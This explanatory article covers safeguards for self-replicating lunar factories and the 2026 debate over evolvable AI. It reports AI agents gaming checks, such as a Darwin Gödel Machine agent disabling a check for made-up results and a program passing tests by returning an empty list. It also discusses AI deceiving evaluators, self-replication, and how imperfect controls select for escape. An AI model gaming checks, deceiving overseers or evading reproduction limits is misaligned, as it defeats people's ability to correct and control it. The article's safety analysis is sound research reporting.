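Safety does not seem to have become a major research topic in the field either. In *Autonomous (re)production, learning and bio-inspired robotics workshop* (2024), Tyrrell, Hart and colleagues, who led ARE, look back on a meeting held in York in October 2022. They give eleven examples of areas that the papers addressed, and none is a safety measure. The closest is the manufacturability and viability of genotypes, that is, whether a robot can be built and can function.

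Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have since made a similar proposal for AI. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want humans to keep "absolute and complete" centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they write that their critic agrees uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thinks they overstate how close it is.

In 2019 Eiben himself, writing with Ellery, rejected full centralisation as impractical for machines that would build industry on the Moon from local materials, because it gives up most of the benefit of self-replication. A centre that makes four robots a day will keep making four a day, whereas machines that copy themselves could turn one small shipment from Earth into a huge workforce. Ellery and Eiben also doubted that people could fully control learning and evolution by steering them, and warned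 that partial control is more dangerous than none because it creates an illusion of control. They therefore looked for safeguards that would let the machines copy themselves but prevent the copies from changing, and would let people cut off the machines' supply of essential materials.

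## Safeguards designed for self-replicating machines on the Moon

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, wants to send a single factory to the Moon that would dig up rock, refine it, and print and assemble a copy of itself. The copies would make further copies, and Ellery and Eiben expect these factories to build large numbers of small solar power satellites. NASA considered a similar idea in *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), which proposed a remotely controlled lunar factory that could build copies of itself, each able to do the same.

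Nobody has built Ellery's factory, and its safeguards exist only as designs. His group has 3D-printed an electric motor but had not printed a working computer by 2022. The group plans to use vacuum tubes because they need only a few materials, all available on the Moon. Tubes are bulky, so small analogue neural networks, rather than conventional processors, would control the machines. The group has tested a circuit of two artificial neurons, which steered a desktop robot around obstacles.

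### How fast the machines would multiply

Ellery and Eiben calculate the number of machines, P, from the number of offspring each machine has per generation, r, and the number of generations, m:

P = (1 + r)¹ + (1 + r)² + … + (1 + r)ᵐ

With two offspring per generation and 13 generations, P is about 2.4 million.

This formula counts many machines more than once. If every machine keeps working and makes two copies in each generation, one machine becomes three, then nine, then 27. The last term of the sum, 3¹³ or about 1.6 million, therefore includes all the earlier machines. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) uses that term alone for the lunar population, but its figure of 424 billion machines for exploring the Galaxy comes from the full sum.

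The choice of formula matters less for safety than whether parents keep reproducing. If each machine made two copies and then stopped, there would be 16,383 machines after 13 generations, about a hundredth as many as if each had continued.

### Six layers of defence

Ellery and Eiben took the idea of layered defence from the Royal Navy, which learned in the Falklands War to protect ships from aircraft in several ways at once. They sort the options by where production happens and whether the copies vary.

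| | Central production | Distributed production |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Conventional factory | Self-replicators that do not evolve |
| Varied copies | EvoSphere | Self-replicators that evolve |

Ellery and Eiben consider six layers of safeguards. They rejected the most drastic, central production; Ellery wants distributed production of identical copies. Two layers are kill switches that withhold supplies, one controlled from Earth and one from the Moon. A fourth fixes the connection strengths in the neural networks so that machines cannot learn. A fifth lets machines receive messages but not send them to one another, which prevents them from pooling computing power. The sixth uses error-correcting codes to keep every copy of the genotype the same. Ellery and Eiben rely mainly on the two kill switches and the error correction.

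The ban on learning creates a practical problem because each network needs some adjustment after construction, as no two printed analogue circuits behave identically. Ellery and Eiben have not settled how to allow this adjustment without also allowing learning. The ban on sending messages could make the machines harder to monitor, unless they had a separate channel to people that other machines could not use.

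### Withholding salt and metals

The Moon has very little sodium or chlorine, so Ellery's factories would need salt from Earth. They would use it to make hydrochloric acid, which breaks down lunar minerals, and calcium chloride, which they would melt to form a bath where an electric current extracts metal from ore. People at a central site at the lunar south pole would mine tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from the remains of metallic asteroids and distribute them to the machines.

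| Withheld supply | Who controls it | What the machines could no longer make |
|---|---|---|
| Salt | People on Earth | Aluminium-nickel-cobalt magnets for motors, light sensors, transparent glass, piezoelectric sensors, silicone plastics and oils, drilling mud, binder for lunar soil, fresh electrodes and electrolyte for extracting metal |
| Tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium | A depot on the Moon | Ferrite magnets for motors, tool steel, vacuum-tube cathodes, light sensors, and the nickel alloys permalloy and kovar |

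Ellery and Eiben expect a shortage of either the metals or salt to stop the machines from making motors. This is convincing for the metals, because both kinds of magnet in the design need cobalt. It is less certain for salt, because ferrite magnets don't depend on it, so motors designed around them might still be possible. Extracting metal would still be difficult, though, once the electrolyte ran out.

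The salt switch might also act slowly. Salt mostly helps with the chemistry and does not end up in the finished machine, and the design recovers it for reuse. A factory that recovered 99% of its salt in each cycle would still have half its stock after 69 cycles. New factories would need their own stocks, however, so fast growth would quickly use up any reserve. Even if the machines had stored as much salt as they had used to fill every factory so far, the population could only double, which is less than one generation's growth.

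Fast growth would also strain the depot. In the last of the 13 generations, the machines would build about 1.06 million copies. If a generation took a year, the depot would have to supply about 2,900 new machines a day. Ellery and Eiben warn that central supply hubs would become bottlenecks. Opening more depots would help, but people would then have more depots to shut.

They also note that the salt switch would not be possible on Mars. The likely reason is that Martian soil contains plenty of sodium and chlorine, so machines there could make their own salt. The Moon also has these elements, though they are scarce. A machine that could collect traces of them from ordinary rock would escape Earth's control, and if the machines could evolve, a shortage of salt would strongly favour any that did so.

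Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, call a part that a replicator needs but cannot make a "vitamin". They describe gut bacteria engineered to be unable to make thymidine, a building block of DNA. The bacteria can live in the gut, where thymidine is available, but die within 72 hours outside it. Guidelines that Freitas and Merkle helped to draft for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, recommend vitamins that do not exist in any natural environment. A complex manufactured part, such as a processor, would come much closer to meeting that standard than salt, which occurs naturally.

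### Building from salvaged parts

Machines cut off from fresh supplies could still take parts from other machines. Robots at Columbia University show part of how this could happen. For *Robot Metabolism* (2024), Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues built bar-shaped modules called Truss Links, which can lengthen from 28 to 43 cm and have a magnetic connector at each end. A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards.

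Six links first joined into a triangle and a three-pointed star. The triangle then absorbed the star, and the combined robot crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a gentle slope. In another experiment, a robot dropped a link that was simulating a run-down battery and replaced it with one it had found. A completed robot could also lift a flat arrangement of links so that they could form another tetrahedron, which worked in three of the last ten attempts.

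These robots are far from able to survive a supply cut on their own. A person controlled them from a keyboard, and every link came ready-made, with its own motors and batteries, and contained more than $200 of materials. When Wyder and colleagues simulated six links moving at random, no tetrahedron formed in 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each.

The experiments show why withholding materials may not stop reproduction completely. A machine that takes a working motor from another does not need salt or cobalt to make one. Designers could build motors that break when removed, but Ellery's machines would have refineries and might recover the cobalt from the scrap. Ellery and Eiben point out that an evolving population would waste resources unless it scavenged its failed machines efficiently.

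Cutting off the supply of parts would limit the population's growth, but the machines could still evolve, as could modular robots cut off from a reproduction centre. If the copies varied, a shortage would favour those best at obtaining parts, perhaps by dismantling machines that still worked.

### Keeping every copy the same

Ellery and Eiben want to stop evolution by removing the copying errors that supply its variation. Ellery plans to store each genotype in magnetic core memory, which holds each bit in a small magnetic ring. This type of memory tolerates radiation well, and NASA used it in the Apollo guidance computers.

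The simplest protection is to store several copies of the genotype and set each bit to the value that most copies share. Suppose a genotype has a billion bits and each bit has a 10⁻¹² chance of being miscopied. An unprotected copy contains 10⁹ × 10⁻¹² = 0.001 errors on average. Among 1.6 million machines, about 1,600 would start with a new error.

With three independent copies and majority voting, a bit comes out wrong only if at least two copies have that bit wrong. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is about 3 × (10⁻¹²)² = 3 × 10⁻²⁴ per bit, or 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ errors per genotype. The chance of even one error among 1.6 million machines would be about 1 in 200 million.

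Ellery and Eiben suggest keeping five copies of the genotype for voting, like the five computers on the Space Shuttle. But at the density Ellery gives for 1960s core memory, about a million bits per cubic metre, five copies of a billion-bit genotype would fill two Olympic swimming pools. A practical lunar machine would need a much shorter genotype or much denser memory.

Error-correcting codes use less space. They add check bits calculated from the data, which a decoder uses to locate and repair errors. One Reed–Solomon code used by spacecraft adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data, which makes the file only 14% longer. It can repair up to 16 damaged symbols anywhere in each 255-symbol block. Each symbol is a group of eight bits, so damage to several neighbouring bits may count as only one or two errors. Ellery and Eiben would apply several codes in succession, as spacecraft do,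 until the error rate was low enough.

They consider a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ errors per bit desirable. At that rate, copying a billion-bit genotype a million times would still produce about one error. They accept that error correction may only slow evolution, so that copying errors arise "later rather than sooner".

### Errors that correction would miss

The calculation for three copies depends on their failing independently, but copies in core memory could fail together. Reading a bit in core memory erases it, so the machine must then write it back. If a machine reads all three copies at once to vote, a power failure at that moment could damage the same bit in each. If only one error in a million affected all three copies in this way, the rate would rise to 10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁹ = 10⁻⁹ errors per genotype, over 300,000 times the earlier figure. Reading the copies at different times, with separate equipment,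 would make shared errors less likely.

Mutation could also break the corrector, because the genotype contains the instructions for building it. If a machine's voting circuit always accepted the first copy, its offspring would receive genotypes with 0.001 errors on average instead of 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. They would also inherit the faulty circuit, so the higher error rate would continue through the lineage. Ellery describes a similar problem in human cells, where defects in the genes for one kind of DNA repair can raise the mutation rate a hundredfold or a thousandfold and lead to cancer.

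Some inherited differences might not involve the genotype. Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, who points out that a badly built robot arm might build other arms with the same fault. Error correction would not detect the fault, because every copy of the genotype would be perfect. If the fault made the arm work faster, it could spread. People could guard against this by measuring each new arm against a fixed standard that came from somewhere other than its parent.

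### Counting the generations

Ellery's 2022 design adds a limit on the number of generations, modelled on telomeres, the protective caps at the ends of chromosomes. In most human body cells, telomeres shorten each time the cell divides. After about 50 divisions, they are too short for the cell to divide again.

Ellery's version is a row of blank memory cells attached to the genotype. Before reproducing, a machine physically removes one cell from its own row and gives its offspring rows of the same reduced length. A machine with no cells left cannot reproduce. If each machine had two offspring per generation, starting with 13 cells would limit the population to about 1.6 million. Ellery prefers removing a cell to changing a number in software because a physical change is harder to undo.

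Having two offspring per generation makes the design less safe. The machine must remove one cell for each pair of offspring, so it needs a second counter to detect when the pair is complete. If that counter stuck, the machine could keep making offspring without shortening its row again. Ellery compares this to cancer, in which cells escape the normal limit on division. In 85–90% of human tumours, the cells produce telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres. The cells in most other tumours lengthen their telomeres by a different method.

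The harm from a stuck counter would depend on whether the offspring inherited the fault. If they did not, their counters would still work, so only the faulty machine would produce extra lineages, and each of those would eventually stop. If they did, none of them would shorten their rows, and the population could grow exponentially without limit. Error correction would make an inherited fault less likely, and Ellery and Eiben had already suggested in 2019 that majority voting could protect a copy counter.

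Physically removing cells is also less secure than it sounds. A parent has to build a new row for each offspring, so it must be able to make the same cells it removes from its own row. An error that made it build a longer row would reset the limit.

The second counter would be unnecessary if each machine had only one offspring per generation. By Ellery's figures, reaching 1.5 million machines would then take 20 or 21 generations instead of 13. That delay might be acceptable for a project on the Moon, since the machines would no longer contain the part most likely to cause runaway growth.

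Ellery instead proposes storing a computer virus in every machine as a last line of defence. If the machine started a third offspring in one generation, the virus would rewrite its neural networks so that they could do little except output their own connection strengths. He considered setting all the connections to zero, but thin metal whiskers can grow between electrical parts and might reconnect the circuits. The virus would still need a way to detect the third offspring, and it would never start if it relied on the same counter that had stuck.

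Von Tiesenhausen (1982) of NASA suggested in *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* that factories dismantle their reproductive machinery once they no longer needed it and use the parts for production. Dismantling would be harder to reverse than a counter, except that he also wanted factories to be able to convert production equipment back into reproductive machinery if people needed more factories.

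### Machines designed not to evolve

Freitas and Merkle think designers can make replicators "inherently safe", meaning unable to survive mutation, evolve, or compete with living things for resources. Their book is mainly about molecular machines, but much of its advice applies to machines of any size.

One method is to make mutants fail. A machine could calculate a checksum, a short number derived from its whole genotype, and not build anything if the checksum differed from the expected value. A 32-bit checksum would accept only about one in 4.3 billion randomly scrambled genotypes. The Foresight guidelines go further and recommend encrypting the instructions so that any copying error would turn them into nonsense. A wrong bit that might make a leg slightly longer in an ordinary genotype, which could be an improvement, should ruin the design in an encrypted one. Both methods depend on a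 checking or decoding device that works properly.

The form of the genotype also affects how readily machines can evolve. Von Neumann preferred step-by-step building instructions to a blueprint, which describes the finished machine. With instructions, a mutation in an early step can change the whole body, while one in a late step makes a small adjustment, so selection has a wide range of changes to act on. Freitas and Merkle therefore recommend a blueprint for machines that should not evolve. They also advise against mixing genotypes from two parents, a method used in the Robot Baby Project.

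Small random changes usually break designs made by human engineers, which can help prevent those designs from evolving. Ellery and Eiben mention experiments in Avida which indicate that a program can copy itself and still be unable to evolve, if every possible mutation stops it from copying. Evolved designs are less likely to be this fragile, because each one descends from a long series of designs that worked despite small random changes. An evolved robot would therefore be a poor choice for a machine that must never evolve again.

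The most thorough option is to leave the genotype out of the machines. In what Freitas and Merkle call the broadcast architecture, a central computer sends instructions to all the machines, which carry them out one by one without storing the complete plan. Similarly, the ribosomes in living cells make proteins by following instructions sent from the nucleus. Von Tiesenhausen had suggested a partial version in which the first factory would keep the master plan and give its copies only the programs they needed for their work.

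In a broadcast system, machines cannot build anything without transmitted instructions, so people can stop reproduction by switching off the transmitter. This is more reliable than sending a stop command, which a damaged or altered machine might not receive or act on. Switching off the transmitter could also shut down machines already at work if their hardware required a continuous signal. Freitas and Merkle cite televised robot combat, whose rules required every robot to cut power to its wheels and weapons within a second of losing its radio signal.

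The transmitter then becomes the part that people have to protect. Anyone who could imitate its signal could direct the machines, which is one reason to encrypt the signal. A machine with enough memory could also record the instructions and replay them later, so designers would need to keep its memory small. Construction defects that pass from one robot arm to another could also persist, but only while the broadcasts continued.

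### What exact copying gives up

All the measures that prevent heritable change also prevent the adaptation that evolutionary robotics is meant to produce. Ellery's machines would work in an unfamiliar place, as ARE's robots were meant to, but with one fixed design and no ability to learn. If lunar dust wore out a bearing sooner than expected, all 1.6 million machines would have the same weakness, and so would all their offspring.

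Ellery and Eiben consider allowing some evolution but steering it with a more detailed fitness function. Ellery had helped evolve the chassis of a planetary rover in a computer model, including the number and size of its wheels, by selecting for how hard it could pull on soft ground. That worked because people ran the model and controlled the fitness function. Neither author knows how to build a fitness function into a machine that copies itself.

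People could instead evolve designs on Earth and copy only the best one on the Moon. This would keep some of the benefits of evolution, but the machines could not adapt to anything the tests on Earth had missed. An evolved design would probably tolerate further mutations, so the designers would also have to re-encode it to make those mutations break it.

Broadcasting instructions could preserve more of the machines' ability to adapt. Freitas and Merkle see it as an advantage that people can quickly redirect the machines to build something new. A central computer could send slightly different designs to different machines, compare the results and broadcast the best designs to the rest. The designs would evolve, but only in a computer that people controlled, and no machine would carry a genotype to pass on. However, the machines would have to report their results, and nobody has tried this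 with self-replicating machines. It would also be of little use for the interstellar probes that Ellery has in mind, because instructions would take years to arrive. He thinks error correction would still work on those probes, but supply switches would not.

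## The 2026 dispute over AI systems that could evolve

Ellery's lunar factories would need salt and cobalt to copy themselves, but AI software needs only a computer, so a shortage of materials would do much less to stop it from multiplying. On 20 April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that AI systems may soon be able to evolve. The philosopher Maarten Boudry answered that they overstated how close the danger was, and the argument continued into July.

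### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller and colleagues define evolvable AI as systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". A whole AI agent could evolve, or only part of one, such as its prompt, the written instructions that steer a language model. Researchers already evolve such parts. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a summary of the paper in The Brighter Side of News, mentions EvoPrompt, which improves prompts through variation and selection. AutoML-Zero started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered core ideas of machine learning.

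In these cases, which Müller and colleagues call the breeder scenario, people set the score and decide which variants to copy. In their ecosystem scenario, nobody sets a score. AI variants compete in an open environment, and those that spread, persist, take resources or get around restrictions leave the most copies. Müller and colleagues consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe, but worry that it could weaken human control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, farmers bred animals for traits that did not affect people's control over their reproduction, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it deceive people and escape.

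AI systems that evolve would not need great intelligence to be dangerous. The rabies virus, for example, changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Eiben and colleagues made a similar point about robots no cleverer than ants.

The main evidence comes from digital organisms like those in Avida. In Tierra, which Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago, some programs evolved into parasites, which skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. The hosts evolved resistance, and other programs then evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats invaded them.

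Tierra shows that copying, variation and scarce memory can produce cheating without intelligence or intent. But it is poor evidence of how soon AI systems might compete in this way, because its programs could copy themselves from the start and did little else, whereas people build AI systems to do other work.

The two scenarios can also overlap. Cicala (2026) reports in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* that the tasks in a digital environment shaped how programs copied themselves, and that copying changed how the programs evolved to solve problems. People who set only the tasks may therefore affect replication without meaning to.

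Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could become a "major transition", a reorganisation of life comparable to the origin of DNA or of multicellular bodies. The biologist Rob Brooks doubts that it has reached that point. He notes in *The evolution of AI* (Open Forum, 2026) that similar trends, such as growing complexity, also occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. The warning about control does not depend on whether evolvable AI is a major transition.

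### How imperfect control selects for escape

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the paper's central warning is that imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help AI systems escape that control. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way.

Suppose a limit on copying holds ordinary AI lineages at one copy per generation, so they only replace themselves. A variant that evades the limit leaves 1.1 copies. If there is one variant for every million ordinary systems at the start, the ratio of variants to ordinary systems after t generations is

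1.1ᵗ ÷ 1,000,000

The ratio reaches 1 after about 145 generations. The variant makes up less than 1% of the population for the first 96, then grows to half in fewer than 50 more. People who inspected small random samples could easily miss it for most of that time.

The table repeats the calculation for other copying rates. The last column shows the share of the variant that people would have to remove each generation to stop its numbers from growing.

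| Copies the variant leaves per generation | Generations until it equals the rest | Share people must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1,388 | 1% |
| 1.1 | 145 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 34 | 33% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% |

These results assume that the variant's offspring inherit its ability to evade the limit. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) calls a trait heritable only if every descendant has it. He proves that if systems with such a trait multiply faster in the long run than those without it, their share of the population approaches 100%. Imperfect inheritance can prevent this. If a tenth of the variant's copies lost the ability to evade the limit, each variant would leave 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 copies that still had it, and the variant would slowly disappear.

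The variant also has to arise, perhaps several times, because its lineage can die out by chance even if each copy leaves 1.1 copies on average. If the number each copy leaves follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, a lineage that starts with one variant has about an 82% chance of dying out. On average, the variant would have to arise about six times for one lineage to last.

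The calculation also assumes that nobody intervenes. If people found and removed 10% of the variants each generation, their numbers would fall even though 90% escaped detection. For much the same reason, vaccination can end an epidemic without reaching everyone. Müller and colleagues are right that the limit would favour evasion, but an imperfect control can still keep evaders rare. However, searching for evaders would favour any new variant that could also avoid the search, so people would have to keep improving their search methods.

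Müller and colleagues conclude that AI reproduction must stay under central human control, much as Eiben and colleagues proposed for robots in 2021. They want people to approve any step by which an AI system deploys or hosts itself, and to review where merged models and add-ons come from. They also recommend licences, audits and routine tests for deception. Requiring approval for every copy would be a stronger safeguard than capping the total, because a variant couldn't leave even one copy without getting past the approval process. But such control would be very hard to impose when anyone can download a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. In a passage quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Müller and colleagues themselves describe copying and modification as cheap in such settings.

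### Boudry's case that AI is domesticated

Boudry agrees that evolution deserves more attention. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he calls natural selection "a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures" and notes that it works in computers as well as in living things. But he disagrees that it already applies to AI in a dangerous form.

Boudry's case builds on *The Selfish Machine?*, an earlier paper he wrote with the philosopher Simon Friederich. They accept that AI development, like dog breeding, can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection: variation, differences in fitness, and inheritance. But they argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and becomes less so when people direct it. Engineers can foresee some effects of a change, redesign a system in one large step, and borrow ideas from unrelated systems, while evolution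 in the wild mostly proceeds through small, undirected changes within separate family lines.

Müller and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from some of the same facts. AI systems can pass on what they have learned and borrow code, much as bacteria acquire resistance genes from other bacteria, so they could adapt faster than random mutation would allow. Both arguments have merit, since borrowing blurs the lineages on which natural selection acts but could also spread a way of evading control to systems that had not evolved it.

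Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose programming agents rewrite their own code, as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry stresses that people still control AI reproduction. He points out that people chose the benchmarks that largely determine which of the machine's agents have offspring, and that none of the agents reproduces on its own outside the experiment. He is right that this is breeding, but breeders can control reproduction and still get something they did not want. One of the agents got a perfect score by disabling a check for made-up results.

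Domestication can also make AI safer, because companies, regulators and customers all favour obedient and helpful systems, sometimes to the point of annoying caution. Müller and colleagues reply that users who download a model may select for very different traits, such as the ability to attract attention or get past filters. Boudry compares these users to the many medieval farmers who bred crops without a central plan. He argues that users would select for many different traits, which makes it less likely that one selfish type of AI will emerge everywhere. If criminals breed AI for attacks, the harm comes from the criminals' aims, not from blind selection.

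Boudry also rejects the idea that greater intelligence makes AI harder to control. Developers have spent decades improving chess programs, which now far outplay every human but are no harder to control. The comparison is weak, however, because chess programs only choose moves, while AI agents can write code and operate other software.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry thinks apparent deception in language models mostly comes from their training on human writing. When developers notice it, they retrain the model, so deception reduces a model's chance of having successors, but only if it is detected.

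Harris models the opposite case, in which AI programs design their own successors but people decide how much computing power each lineage receives. If deceiving those people raises a program's score, evolution selects for deception along with usefulness. Suppose one program is worth 7 points and scores 7, while another is worth 6 but scores 8 by misleading its evaluators. The second program receives more computing power, even though people control reproduction throughout.

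Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgement. That would remove the benefit of fooling an evaluator, but systems could still benefit from exploiting a bad test. GenProg's sorting program, for example, passed its objective tests by returning an empty list. Harris also leaves out communication between AI systems, and his programs cannot change how they design successors in response to what people do.

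Boudry accepts that AI reproducing in the wild would be dangerous and probably very hard to eradicate. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which people would use obedient AI to hunt down escaped AI. He argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct, although he acknowledges that humans wiped out several species of large animals. The outcome would depend partly on speed, since defenders need time to respond to each new variant.

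### Rare failures and the case for acting early

PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's argument, and Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July that breeding can go wrong even while people control it. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by how they behave in tests, and tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

Suppose a system fails once in every 10,000 uses. A thousand independent tests would have a 90% chance of finding no failures, but a million uses after release would produce about 100. It would take about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

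Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders have always worked like this. For thousands of years people judged dogs by their looks and behaviour without knowing anything about genetics. But dogs reproduce slowly and usually stay near people who can notice a problem, whereas software with a rare fault can be running in many places before anyone sees the first failure. A rare failure would start uncontrolled evolution only if it involved copying and the copies inherited whatever caused it.

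Müller and colleagues add that AI systems have already replicated themselves. They do not attribute this to evolution, but they think it could lead to the ecosystem scenario.

They also invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that delaying a technology can cause harm too. Opposition to nuclear power, he says, led to tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. He accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve a special rule, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The two sides agree on one of the most important safeguards and differ mainly over how urgent the danger is.

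### Proposed thresholds and existing rules

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing five properties of an AI system and its surrounding software as a whole. Each property has a counterpart in a population of robots built at a reproduction centre.

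| Property | What to look for in an AI system | Counterpart in robots |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | It can start new copies without people | The centre builds offspring from the robots' genotypes |
| Inheritance | Prompts, memories, tools or code persist | Offspring inherit genotypes, and perhaps controllers |
| Variation | It can rewrite, retrain or merge its parts | Mutation and recombination |
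| Selection | Rewards, benchmarks, sales or survival favour some versions | Test scores and survival at work |
| Access | It can use browsers, cloud computers or robots | The robots can act in the physical world |

Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact AI agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and merged models. Agents could be released only under conditions such as a ban on deploying them unsupervised and on the AI acquiring cloud computing itself. Developers would also have to be able to revoke any version of an agent and test that it shuts down properly in unfamiliar conditions.

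Most of these conditions are prohibitions or requirements, and do not measure how close a system is to evolving. One useful measurement would be the average number of unauthorised copies that each copy produces. A lineage can grow if this average is above one, and will eventually die out if it is below one. The average would be hard to estimate safely before release, because a closed test may not resemble the open internet. For example, Ofria's digital organisms stopped replicating when tested, so their measured average would have been zero.

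Existing rules barely address machine reproduction. The introduction to the European Union's 2024 AI Act lists models that copy themselves as a possible risk of powerful general-purpose AI. But according to Rana and Singh, neither the Act nor the risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is enough to identify when an AI system has become a population of agents that persist, change and undergo selection. Both focus on matters such as intended use, capability, human oversight and cybersecurity. Rana and Singh mention robots only as something an AI system might have access to, so their proposal does not cover robot factories either.

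### How far the argument applies to robots

Selection for escape does not depend on what the evolving things are made of, but robots face physical constraints that software does not. A robot that evaded a limit on reproduction would still need a body for each offspring, from the reproduction centre or elsewhere.

Robots also reproduce slowly. If 360 robots could somehow reproduce every 30 days, and one left 10% more offspring than the others, its descendants would equal the rest in number after about 62 generations, or five years. This takes fewer generations than in the software example because one robot in 360 is a much larger starting share than one in a million. People would have years to notice the change and could also cut off the supply of parts.

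Controllers avoid much of this delay because they are software. At Eiben's rough estimate of 70 seconds to install and test a controller, 62 generations would take a little over an hour. If the robots could copy controllers to one another, a controller that spread 10% faster than the rest could be running on half of them the same day. The number of robots would stay at 360, so the harm would be limited to what those 360 robots could do.

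Language models could speed this up further. Müller and colleagues count AI-written code for robots among the trends that push AI towards open-ended evolution. According to Sina's *可进化人工智能* (2026), a Chinese summary of their paper, their example is ALTER3, a robot that uses a language model to turn ordinary descriptions of movements into code. If many robots relied on the same model, changing it could alter the behaviour of all of them without any robot passing a controller to another.

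Differences between bodies would slow the spread of controllers, since a controller that suits one body may not suit another. Ellery's lunar machines would lack this protection because they would all have the same design, but his ban on messages between them would stop them from sharing controllers directly.
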